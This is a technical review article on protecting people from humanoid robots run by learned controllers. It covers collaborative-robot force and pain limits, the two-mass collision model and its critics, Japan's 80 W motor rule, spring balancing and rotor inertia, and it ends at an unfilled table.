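# Hardware force limits as a safeguard for humanoid robots run by learned controllers

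## Force-limited robot arms, humanoids and the controllers that drive them

A force limit caps how hard a robot can push, squeeze or strike. Collaborative robot arms work beside people in factories without a fence, so their makers and installers keep force, speed and energy low enough that a bump should not injure anyone. Humanoid robots are now arriving in factories, shops and theme parks. They tend to have stronger joints than collaborative arms, many have to balance, and a growing number are controlled by neural networks whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. It is an open question whether a force limit that the network cannot change would protect people from such a robot. Engineers disagree about where the limit should go, and some would not rely on one at all.

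### Why robots had fences, and how some lost them

The classic industrial robot is a heavy arm that carries out a programmed motion even if someone is in its way. Posch, in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), recounts three of the accidents that shaped the safety rules. In January 1979, Robert Williams, aged 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, jumped over a safety fence instead of unhooking it, which would have cut the robot's power, and then accidentally started the arm. In 1984, an American die-casting operator who had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal and died against the back end of the robot, which he had apparently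 thought was safe.

Two of those three sites already had a barrier. Fences still remained the standard safeguard, usually with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. A fence costs little compared with an industrial robot, and it works without anyone having to predict what the robot will do. But it prevents people and robots from working on a job together. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066, gives this as the reason many operations that need a person had not been open to automation.

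Collaborative arms, or cobots, spread over the past two decades as a way round that. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the usual recipe: a light structure, rounded edges, and sensors that feed a safety-focused control system. ISO/TS 15066 then set out four ways in which a person and an industrial robot may share a space:

- In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while the person is in the shared space, and a certified circuit checks that it does.
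- In hand guiding, the person leads the arm by a control held in the hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as someone approaches, so that it does not hit them while moving.
- In power and force limiting (PFL), the robot may touch people as it works, because force, pressure and energy stay below set limits.

Zanella and colleagues point out that only power and force limiting (PFL) deals with collisions between a robot and a person. It is therefore the model for any proposal to make humanoids safe to touch. The specification lists a maximum force and pressure for each region of the human body, and the installer has to show that the robot stays below these limits.

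The word "cobot" led people to believe that the arm was safe by design, and some took too little care over what it held or where it stood. In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its main standard for robot installations, and dropped the idea that a robot can be collaborative in itself. Only an application can be collaborative, meaning a particular arm with a particular tool doing a particular task. An arm that passes with a soft gripper may fail with a screwdriver. The revision adopted the PFL contact limits unchanged. These rules cover industrial robots, and ISO says only that the principles "can be useful to other areas of robotics".

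### Torque, force, power and energy

A robot's joints mostly rotate, so they produce torque, a turning force measured in newton-metres (N·m). Torque is force multiplied by the length of the lever. A person touched by the arm feels force, measured in newtons (N). A shoulder joint that exerts 100 N·m pushes with 200 N, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms, at a hand half a metre away, and with 400 N halfway along the arm. The same torque limit therefore allows quite different forces, depending on where the arm touches someone and how far the elbow bends.

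Power is the rate of doing work, or force times speed, measured in watts. ISO uses the term in this mechanical sense and warns that it is unrelated to a motor's electrical rating. A moving limb's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A three-kilogram limb has 1.5 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second and 6 joules at two metres per second.

A torque limit caps how hard a joint can push at any instant, but it does not by itself cap the energy the limb has when it hits someone, because even a weak push can build up energy over a long swing. A joint that never exceeds 10 N·m can still put 10 joules into a limb while turning through one radian, about 57 degrees. Zanella and colleagues treat energy as the unifying measure of safety in contact between people and robots, since it links the robot's motion before a collision to the load on the person's body during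 it.

### One command, from network to hand

A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings, such as joint angles, torso tilt and camera images, into joint commands. The network is a very large formula, and training sets its adjustable numbers, either by rewarding good results over many attempts in simulation or by having the network imitate recorded movements. Engineers don't write the rules that link readings to movements, so they can't look them up and check them. Testing helps, but only for situations that resemble the tests. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, an undated consultancy article, notes that humanoids need billions of simulated interactions to master narrow tasks and still generalise poorly. Daniele Pucci, who heads the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, distinguishes cleverness on average from safety in the worst case in the headline of Robotics & Automation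 News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026).

Several layers of much older engineering lie between the neural network and the robot's hand. The following example uses round numbers to describe a humanoid reaching for a box on a shelf.

The policy uses the latest readings to compute a target angle for each joint, called a joint target, and may do this fifty times a second. For example, the right shoulder might be at 30 degrees and have a new target of 40 degrees.

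A feedback loop, a short piece of conventional code that may run a thousand times a second, compares the target with the measured angle and works out a torque. A common rule is

τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

where τ is the torque, q* the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the speed of the joint. K_p is a stiffness and K_d a damping. The joint behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the target while a damper kept it from overshooting. With a stiffness of 200 N·m per radian, a gap of 10 degrees (0.175 radians) calls for 35 N·m.

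To produce a torque of 35 N·m at the shoulder, the motor drive, the electronics that feed the motor, converts that torque into a required current. It can do this because a motor's torque is nearly proportional to its current. The gearbox in this example multiplies the motor's torque by 50 and divides its speed by the same factor, so the motor has to supply only 0.7 N·m, which takes 7 amperes at 0.1 N·m per ampere. If one ignores friction and the arm's own weight, 35 N·m at the shoulder produces a force of 70 N at a hand half a metre away.

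If a person is between the hand and the box, the shoulder stops short and the gap between its target and actual angles stays open. If the policy then moves the target to 60 degrees, the gap grows to 30 degrees, the loop commands about 105 N·m, and the hand presses with about 210 N. The network outputs only an angle, and the layers beneath it produce the force. If the drive limits current to 10 amperes, the joint cannot exert more than 50 N·m, and the hand cannot exert more than about 100 N in a steady press, whatever the target.

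Some humanoids depart from this pattern, with policies that output torques directly or with one network for the task and another for balance. The chain from computation to motor current to gears to limb is still much the same, and a designer could put a limit at any point along it.

| Layer | Form a limit could take | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Gentle behaviour acquired in training | The developer, by retraining; an unfamiliar situation can also defeat it with no change to the network |
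| Joint target | A software clamp on how far or how fast the target may move | Any person or program with write access to the robot's main computer |
| Feedback loop | A ceiling on the computed torque, or a low stiffness | Whoever writes the loop's code; on some robots the main computer sends a new stiffness with every command |
| Motor drive | A maximum current | Anyone with the configuration tool, or the main computer itself, unless the maker locks the setting |
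| Gearbox | A torque limiter, which is a clutch that slips above a set torque | A technician with tools |
| Limb | Low mass, short reach, padding | The designer, or someone who rebuilds the arm |

Limits towards the bottom of the table are harder to tamper with but cruder. A network could in principle learn to push hard on a jammed door and lightly on a shoulder, while a clutch slips at the same torque for both. Certified electronics usually add a separate safety controller outside the chain that checks speed, torque or position and can stop the robot. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes one such onboard unit, which the American company added to its humanoid to override the main control system if it has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

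### Humanoids in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The firm projected more than 50,000 for the full year. It later counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, which brought the nine-month total above 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

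These totals are uncertain. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipments for the same half-year, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Figures from a third firm, Smart Analytics Global, in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* imply about 19,000. A Chinese industry report covered by Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, puts China's shipments alone above 40,000. Part of the difference may come from what each source counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint's market survey includes wheeled two-armed robots as well as walking ones, and a robot on a broad wheeled base does not topple when the power goes off.

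Most of these robots do not do factory work. In Counterpoint Research's breakdown for the half-year, entertainment, performance, data production and research together accounted for more than 60% of shipments, and service and guidance for about 19%. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, which comes to roughly 4,000 machines. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, which appears to contradict Counterpoint, but its commercial category could include robots that a company rents out for stage shows. Two other sources support Counterpoint's breakdown. IDC (2026) found more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. *Humanoid robot production surges* (Wang, 2026) reports that only around a tenth of the 20,000 or more humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world applications.

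In factories and warehouses, most humanoids still appear to work behind barriers. The evidence is limited because market counts sort robots by use, not by whether a fence surrounds them. McKinsey describes humanoid work as "semisegregated" wherever site safety policy is strict, and Agility Robotics keeps every humanoid it has deployed inside a barrier. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that this is starting to change and that proving the robots safe is harder. Public places often have no barriers. DIGITIMES attributes the latest growth mainly to retail, theme parks and public venues, where the people nearby have had no safety training, and Agility complains of demonstrations in which robots bump into or strike bystanders. Standards bodies are still writing the safety rules for robots that must balance.

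### Where the safeguard could go

There are four competing approaches to protecting people from these robots. The first is to build the force limit into the joint's mechanics, with clutches, springs and weak or easily back-driven motors, so that no software can exceed it. The second is to put certified electronics between the controller and the motor to hold torque and speed under a ceiling that can be adjusted to the task. The third is to train the controller itself to be gentle, on the grounds that only the controller can tell a person from a box. The fourth is to keep people at a distance or make the robot smaller and lighter, on the view that safe contact with a full-sized machine is not achievable, at least for now.

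Three questions divide them. The first is whether limiting torque limits injury, since a moving or falling body carries energy that no motor limit can remove. If it does not, both kinds of hardware limit lose much of their appeal, and keeping robots light and away from people becomes more attractive. The second is whether a balancing robot can do useful work within such limits, when recovering from a stumble may take far more torque than is safe against a person's hand. The third is whether anyone can prevent the learned controller from overriding the limit, and prove that the limit works.

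## How collaborative-robot standards turn pain thresholds into speed limits

The force limits for collaborative arms are based on an experiment in which volunteers signalled when pressure began to hurt, and on older research into minor injuries. A simple collision model then converts each force limit into a maximum speed for the arm. Designers who use the same method to make a humanoid safe to touch start with these limits and this model.

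### Where the limits come from

From 2011 to 2014, researchers at the University of Mainz measured how hard a machine can press on a person before it hurts. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, paid for the work. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers, at 29 points between the forehead and the calf. The apparatus pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against the skin with steadily increasing force, and the volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became painful. The team measured every point three times, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

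Pain thresholds varied widely between volunteers. On the chewing muscle the median was 15 N, about the weight of a large bottle of water, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain by 9 N and another tenth felt none until the force passed 26 N. On the pad of the index finger the median was 58 N. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force, while age made little difference. The plunger left 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, and Muttray and colleagues concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping a healthy person. They warned against applying it to people who are ill.

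The standard's pressure limits, in newtons per square centimetre, come from this experiment. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet for installers, notes that they are set at the third quartile of the measured thresholds. Three-quarters of the volunteers had a threshold below that value, so a contact exactly at the limit would hurt most people a little.

The force limits, in newtons, by contrast, come from 180 publications reviewed by DGUV's own institute. It set them at the onset of injuries too slight for the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which trauma doctors use. A robot has to stay within both the pressure and force limits. It usually reaches the pressure limit first when its tool has edges, and the force limit first when the contact surface is broad or padded, because a soft, heavy push can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over without putting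 much pressure on the skin.

A moving arm usually strikes first and presses afterwards. For a transient contact, an impact of under half a second from which the body part can recoil, the specification doubles most of the limits for slow pressing, but not those for the skull and face. DGUV traces the doubling to two older papers and says that the literature supports at least that factor, and usually a higher one.

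The table gives DGUV's forces and tissue stiffnesses for four body regions. The last column gives the mass that the specification assigns to each region, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

| Body region | Sustained force (N) | Brief force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
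| Hands and fingers | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |

DGUV tells installers to arrange the workplace so that the arm cannot reach anyone's head, and it forbids all contact with the eyes or larynx. Keeping the arm away from people's heads is often easy when it is bolted to a bench, but a robot that walks around with its hands at chest height has no fixed workplace to arrange.

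### From a force to a speed

An installer can set the robot's speed in advance but not the force of an impact, which depends on what the arm hits. To relate the two, the specification models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass m_R at the point of contact and approaches at speed v. The body part has mass m_H and is at rest, and the spring, of stiffness k, represents the tissue between them.

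On contact the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The compression, and with it the force, is greatest at the moment when both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this shared speed is

v_c = m_R v / (m_R + m_H)

Before the impact the robot's kinetic energy was ½ m_R v². At greatest compression the two bodies together have ½ (m_R + m_H) v_c². The difference has gone into the tissue, and substituting for v_c gives

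½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v_c² = ½ μ v², with μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass of the pair. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses.

A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with force F = kx and stores energy ½kx². Written in terms of force, the tissue energy is

U = F² / 2k

If F is the highest force the body region may bear, the impact must not put more than this U into the tissue. Setting ½ μ v² equal to F²/2k gives the speed limit:

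v = F / √(kμ)

The permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force and inversely proportional to the square roots of the stiffness and the reduced mass. If the body part cannot move, an arm must have a quarter of the mass to be allowed twice the speed. As Zanella and colleagues point out, only the moment of greatest compression matters, so it makes no difference whether the arm then bounces off or stays put. The speed in the formula is relative, so if someone leans towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm's own permitted speed falls by 0.3 m/s.

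This derivation leaves out the motors. It models the robot as a single moving mass, with nothing driving it forward during the impact.

### A 6 kg arm against a chest

Suppose an arm has 10 kg of moving parts and carries a 1 kg tool. The specification estimates an arm's effective mass, the mass it presents at the point of contact, as half the moving mass plus the load, which here gives 6 kg. If the arm strikes the chest of someone who is free to step back, the brief limit of 280 N applies:

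- U = 280² / (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 J
- μ = (6 × 40) / (6 + 40) ≈ 5.2 kg
- v = 280 / √(25,000 × 5.2) ≈ 0.78 m/s

That is roughly half of walking pace, and the tissue absorbs about as much energy as a one-kilogram bag gains by falling 16 centimetres.

If the same person is standing against a wall, the chest cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy body and μ rises to the full 6 kg. On a strict reading, the sustained limit of 140 N also applies, and the speed limit falls to 140 / √(25,000 × 6) ≈ 0.36 m/s. For the face, the same arm may move at up to 0.15 m/s in a free impact and 0.10 m/s in a clamped one. Zanella and colleagues calculate the same two limits for a Franka Panda, a light research arm, and note that an installer who cannot tell which body part the arm might hit has to apply the face's limit everywhere. By their calculation, an arm that could reliably recognise the body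 part and rule out clamping could often move more than ten times as fast.

Hands are the hardest case in practice, because people reach into the work. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula to two commercial arms coming down on a hand lying on a table. The resulting speed limits were 0.16 m/s for the KUKA LBR iiwa, with an effective mass of about 10 kg, and 0.13 m/s for the UR10e, with an effective mass of about 15 kg, which at that speed takes nearly eight seconds to travel a metre.

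A free hand counts as only 0.6 kg, so the reduced mass μ stays below 0.6 kg however heavy the robot is. The permitted speed therefore never drops below 1.3 m/s, even for a one-tonne machine. Zanella and colleagues caution that a heavy robot keeps most of its energy after the peak force has passed and can then fling the body part away.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The limits and the method are now in Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, will eventually become a standard of its own. The United States has adopted the new text as R15.06-2025, according to van der Hoeven (2025) in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*.

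Only an application, and no longer a robot, can be called collaborative, because the speed limit depends on the tool as well as the arm. If the 6 kg arm swaps its 1 kg tool for a 5 kg one, its effective mass becomes 10 kg and its limit against a clamped chest falls from 0.36 to 0.28 m/s, which the arm's data sheet would not show.

The companion standard for the robots themselves includes one test of the machine itself. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists among the changes a division of robots into Class I and Class II and a method for measuring the maximum force of a Class I robot. On humanoids, Akshay Chalana, a reader commenting on The Robot Report's article, pointed out that the new definition covers manipulators on mobile platforms but leaves the hazards of moving around to other standards.

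### Pain and injury

In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens and colleagues (2022) object that a limit set at the onset of pain may slow robots down for little benefit, because pain starts well before damage. They also call most of the existing limits preliminary, because the values for blunt contact came from unverified literature data.

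To replace them, the team tested 112 people at 28 points on the body. For impacts, they used a pendulum weighing between 1.9 and 20 kg and raised its speed in steps of 0.05 m/s, or 0.01 m/s on the head, until the volunteer reported slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles in anticipation. Doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle because of the nerves beneath it, so the team estimated that limit from the temple. People tolerated more force in an impact than in a slow pinch, as the standard assumes, but the ratio varied too widely between points for a single factor of two to describe it.

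Nobody was injured. Behrens and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. Since the permitted speed is proportional to the permitted force, a limit set at the onset of bruising would let an arm move about three times as fast, with about nine times the kinetic energy. They call for a debate on whether future standards should allow this.

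Zanella and colleagues note that there is very little good data on mild injury in living people, since most injury research relies on corpses, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. The volunteers in both pain studies were healthy and of working age. A shop or theme park also has children, frail people and people on blood thinners. Three times a metalworker's pain threshold is a poor guide for them. Even the present limits can be too loose for some shapes. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) cites laboratory tests on tissue in which edged objects damaged clamped skin at loads within the ISO limits. Serious skin injury took impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part could move freely.

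### One text, several readings

An installer who accepts the limits still has to decide which one applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 defines its two types of contact inconsistently. One passage distinguishes them by whether the body part can recoil, while another also considers how long the contact lasts. Many modern robot arms detect a collision and spring back, so they may trap a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second, which fits neither definition properly.

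If the installer treats the contact as brief and uses the hand's own mass of 0.6 kg, the UR10e may move at up to 1.25 m/s. Keeping the force limit for brief contact but treating the hand as immovable lowers the permitted speed to 0.28 m/s. Across the four commercial arms that Kirschner and colleagues examined, the permitted speeds for the same accident ranged from 0.28 to 1.29 m/s.

The researchers did not test the faster speeds because they expected forces above the 500 N limit of their measuring device. At the slower speeds, the formula predicted a peak of 280 N for each arm. All four arms exceeded this at the test point nearer the base, with peaks between 289 and 427 N. For contacts with the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the arms unnecessarily.

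Zanella and colleagues find a related flaw. For a clamped body part, they write, the specification lowers the permitted force but leaves the body part's mass unchanged. The effect is small for the chest but large for the hand. That method would let the 6 kg example arm strike a trapped hand at 0.69 m/s, compared with 0.21 m/s if the hand is treated as unable to move.

### How heavy is a moving arm?

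The rule of half the moving mass plus the load has attracted the most criticism. A real arm's effective mass depends on its posture and on the direction of the blow. If someone pushes against the hand of an almost straight arm, along its length, no joint gives way and the arm feels very heavy. Pushed sideways, the same arm swings aside and feels light. The exact expression is

1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

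where u is the direction of contact, M is a matrix of the arm's inertia as felt at its joints, and J is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

In most postures the half-mass rule overstates the mass. For the Franka Panda it gives about 5.5 kg, and Zanella and colleagues calculate that this lowers the permitted speeds to 56% to 90% of the average that the exact formula allows, depending on the body region. In postures where the true mass is higher than the estimate, the rule lets the arm move too fast. Thumm and colleagues agree with the rule's critics that the exact mass should be used instead. They also object to a provision in the final draft of the 2025 standard that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. By the two-mass formula, an arm with an effective mass above about 17 kg would exceed even the short-term limit for a trapped hand at that speed.

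But a more accurate mass does not make the formula's prediction accurate. Kirschner and colleagues used a full model of the Franka arm to calculate an effective mass of 2.9 kg in their test posture. With that mass, the formula allowed 0.55 m/s against a trapped hand, and the measured force reached 413 N when it should have been 280 N. With the cruder half-mass estimate, the measured force was 289 N. The formula probably fails because it treats the arm as a coasting mass, whereas the motors keep driving the arm until its controller detects the collision and reacts. Kirschner and colleagues think a usable model would have to include the arm's sensitivity to contact and its braking distance. The half-mass rule's inaccuracy therefore seems to act as a margin that happens to cover effects the formula omits, though not reliably.

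Svarny and colleagues made the fullest measurements of these forces, recording 934 collisions with a measuring device. The peak force more than doubled between one part of the workspace and another, and was highest low down and close to the base. The formula gives one value for the whole workspace, so it was too high in some places and too low in others. The controller's reaction also mattered. The UR10e bounced off the device, so contact was brief even though the hand would have been trapped, and they judged that the arm could safely move at 0.36 m/s at a favourable spot instead of 0.13 m/s. The KUKA arm kept oscillating against the device, and tightening its limit on external joint torque from 30 to 10 N·m reduced the impact forces by only about 5% on average.

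### The case for a crude method

Defenders of the method can answer much of this criticism. DGUV considers both the force limits and the doubling "sufficiently conservative", and the literature it cites mostly supports a factor above two. A limit based on injury would need data that nobody has. Zanella and colleagues, though critical, accept pain as a cautious stand-in for injury, since contact below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

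The half-mass rule is also practical, because an installer can apply it with a set of scales. The exact formula needs the inertia of every link, which manufacturers often don't publish. Kirschner and colleagues found reliable manufacturer figures for only one of their four arms. Many small firms have neither the data nor the staff to apply a more complex rule.

The formula is mainly a planning aid. DGUV expects the installer to measure the contact forces unless reliable experience of them already exists. The measuring device uses a spring to stand in for human tissue. It stays bolted down even in tests of free impacts, so it overstates the force on a body part that could recoil. The installer may count only those force and speed limits that are rated safety functions, and has to switch off any others or assume the worst case. If the reading is too high, the installer has to slow the arm or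 change the tool, whatever the formula predicted.

Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes of measurement to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body region, and they estimate that three points and two regions would take more than five hours. They conclude that this makes frequently changing workplaces uneconomical, because any change to the cell requires new measurements. DGUV reduces the work by letting the installer test a few selected contacts, provided the arm's path is well planned. A humanoid whose learned policy generates new movements as it runs has no planned path from which to select contacts, and any gentleness it learned in training would not count in the test.

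## The case for limits built into the joint's mechanics

Engineers who want the limit in the joint itself argue that if a motor cannot push hard, it needs no software to make it harmless, whether its commands come from a well-tested program, a faulty one or a neural network operating far outside its training.

Machine-safety practice supports building limits into the joint's mechanics. Under ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery, the designer first reduces a hazard by changing the machine, then adds safeguards, and only then warns the user about the remaining risk. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for manufacturing, gives low-power drives that prevent an arm from crushing someone as an example of the first step, and a force restriction in the control system as an example of the second. The robot standards are less strict about this order. *Safety of Industrial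 Robots* (Fryman and Matthias, 2012) explains that power and force limiting may rest on inherent design, safety-rated control, or both.

Roboticists have recently made the same case for robots with learned controllers. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) write that active protection can fail when the sensors stop detecting the person, the prediction of the person's movement is wrong, or the feedback arrives late. Even then, low inertia, compliance and energy dissipation can soften an impact. They also want explicit limits on contact force in the controller, because they do not think mechanics is enough.

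### Rules written at the motor

Japan wrote this idea into law in 1983. An ordinance in force from July that year required employers to guard against collisions with running industrial robots, for example with fences. *Labor Law*, a review of that year's Japanese legislation by Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, links the ordinance to a rising number of deaths and injuries and calls the measures belated. A notification from the same year excluded low-power machines from the definition of an industrial robot. According to the Japan Robot Association's summary of the rules, *産業用ロボット関連法規(抜粋)* (2018), a machine is exempt if its largest motor has a rated output of 80 W or less. Only the largest motor counts, so a robot with fifteen 80 W motors, 1,200 W in all, would be exempt.

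Manufacturers designed robots with motors of 80 W or less so that they would be exempt from the separation rules. Kawada's Nextage, a two-armed factory robot with a head and torso but no legs, uses only such motors and can stand at a workbench beside people. The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers (JSME, 2016) describes an arm whose main joints turn horizontally, so that gravity puts no load on them. The lifting axis is in the base and has a mechanism that compensates for the weight. This design allowed every axis to run on a motor of 80 W or less.

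The international standard took a similar approach for a few years. ISO 10218-1:2006, published in June 2006 and since withdrawn, allowed people and robots to work together if the robot met any one of three conditions: a tool speed of at most 0.25 m/s, a dynamic power of at most 80 W, or a static force of at most 150 N. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), who report these conditions in *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009), objected that the figures had no basis in biomechanics. They considered the limits far too strict for blunt impacts, yet the standard ignored sharp tools, which would need even lower limits.

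The 2011 edition dropped the figures. In *サービス･介護分野で人と協働するロボットの安全評価*, a presentation from Japan's occupational safety institute, 池田 (Ikeda) marks the old guide value of 150 N (80 W) as deleted. The sustained limits now in use for the hand, chest, skull and face are all below 150 N, and the limit for the face is less than half that. Haddadin and colleagues judged the old figures against the risk of broken bones, while the current limits are meant to prevent pain and very slight injury.

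Japan kept its 80 W exemption but opened a second route for stronger robots. Kawasaki Robotics complained in its *e-News No. 25* (2013) that ISO standards allowed people to work with robots, while the 80 W rule left it unclear whether Japanese factories could do the same. *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) recounts how the labour ministry amended its rules that December to permit such work. An employer may now omit the fence if a risk assessment finds no remaining danger from contact, or if the robot meets the 2011 ISO standards and has documents to prove it.

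The ministry still singled out mechanical limits. MHLW's *産業用ロボットと人との協働作業が可能となる安全基準を明確化しました* (2013), a leaflet for employers, lets them treat a robot's force and energy as posing no danger if, for example, its structure, rather than its control, guarantees that it stays below the force and energy values ISO was then drafting. Ikeda likewise treats the surviving 80 W exemption as equivalent to an inherently safe condition.

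A similar idea returned in the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-1, which puts weak robots in a separate class, Class I. A robot's class depends on its mass, maximum force and maximum speed, according to IDEC, a maker of safety components. The Robot Report writes that Class I robots may do certain collaborative tasks without any safety features. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into the other class.

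### What a small motor does not limit

A motor's power rating is a rough guide to how hard the robot can push. A motor that delivers 80 W at 3,000 revolutions a minute produces about 0.25 N·m. A 50:1 gearbox raises that to 13 N·m at the joint, or 25 N at a hand half a metre away. A 200:1 gearbox raises it to 51 N·m and about 100 N, at a quarter of the speed. Many motors can also exceed their rated torque about threefold for a few seconds. 芳司, 池田 and colleagues (2014), in *産業用ロボットの安全作業条件に関する考察*, therefore measured the force that motors of around 80 W exert on an operator and used the measurements to assess the risk. Earlier researchers at the same Japanese institute, JNIOSH, started from a pain tolerance of 57.7 N and defined the actuator's output to keep the force below it.

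An almost straight arm can turn even a small elbow torque into a large force. If someone's head is between the hand and a wall, the arm presses on it like a car jack. The force along the line from shoulder to hand equals the elbow torque divided by the elbow's distance from that line. With 20 N·m at the elbow and a distance of 2 centimetres, the force is 1,000 N, and it increases as the arm straightens further.

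Haddadin and colleagues calculated this effect for DLR's LWR III, a 14 kg research arm with a reach of 1.1 metres. They assume that breaking a person's upper jaw takes 660 N, which the arm could exert while still more than 27 centimetres short of full reach. A mechanical stop at the elbow could keep the arm out of that zone, but would shorten its reach by about a quarter. Collision detection set to a tenth of the maximum joint torque shrank the dangerous zone to about 2 centimetres, but it relies on software, which a purely mechanical design is supposed to do without.

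### Balancing the arm's weight

Much of a motor's torque often goes into holding up the arm. A 4 kg arm whose centre of mass is 0.35 metres from the shoulder needs 13.7 N·m just to stay horizontal, more than the 80 W motor above delivers through a 50:1 gearbox. The PR2, a wheeled research robot from Willow Garage, uses springs to support the weight of its arms, so the motors supply only the torque needed to move the arms and carry any payload.

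In principle, the balance can be exact. Suppose a spring runs from a point at height a above the shoulder to a point at distance b along the arm, and the arm is at angle θ above the horizontal. The spring's length s satisfies

s² = a² + b² − 2ab sin θ

If the spring's pull is proportional to its whole length, which designers can arrange with a cable and pulley, its energy is ½ks². The arm's gravitational energy is mgL sin θ, where m is its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity and L the distance to its centre of mass. The total is

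½k(a² + b²) + (mgL − kab) sin θ

If the designer chooses the spring so that kab = mgL, the total no longer depends on the angle, and the arm stays wherever someone leaves it. For the 4 kg arm, with both attachment points 10 centimetres from the shoulder, the spring needs a stiffness of about 1,370 N/m.

An arm balanced by a spring doesn't fall on anyone when the power goes off, and its motors can be too weak to press hard. The main drawback is reduced payload, because the spring balances only the arm, and a 2 kg box held 0.7 metres from the shoulder requires another 13.7 N·m. The method also assumes an upright shoulder. If a humanoid leans forward by 30 degrees, the spring's torque can be off by up to 7 N·m in some arm positions. The method doesn't help the legs, which have to hold up the whole body.

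### Why the motor's rotor matters in a collision

A motor's rotor, the part that spins, may weigh only a few hundred grams, but gearing makes it act much heavier at the joint. With a gear ratio N, the rotor turns N times as fast as the joint. Its kinetic energy is ½J(Nω)², where J is the rotor's inertia and ω is the joint's speed. This equals ½(N²J)ω², so at the joint the rotor behaves like a body with inertia N²J, called its reflected inertia.

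A shoulder with a 100:1 gearbox and a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² has a reflected inertia of 1 kg·m². Equivalent mass is inertia divided by the square of the distance, so at a hand half a metre away the rotor adds the equivalent of 4 kg. If the limb itself adds 2 kg at the hand and the hand moves at 1 m/s, the limb has 1 joule of kinetic energy and the rotor has 2 joules.

Now the robot's hand strikes a person's hand that is trapped against a table. The previous section's model gives the peak force, with one addition: the motor pushes with a steady force P throughout the impact. When the tissue has compressed by a distance x and the robot has stopped, energy conservation requires

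½mv² + Px = ½kx²

Substituting F = kx and solving for the peak force gives

F = P + √(P² + kmv²)

For the hand, k is 75,000 N/m. With a current limit, the rotor stays locked to the limb through the gears, so m is 6 kg. When a clutch between the gearbox and the limb slips, the rotor keeps spinning and its energy turns into heat in the clutch, so m is only the limb's 2 kg. The table compares the two cases, assuming a rigid gearbox and a motor that pushes up to the limit.

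| Torque limit at the shoulder | Steady push at the hand | Peak force with a current limit | Peak force with a clutch |
|---|---|---|---|
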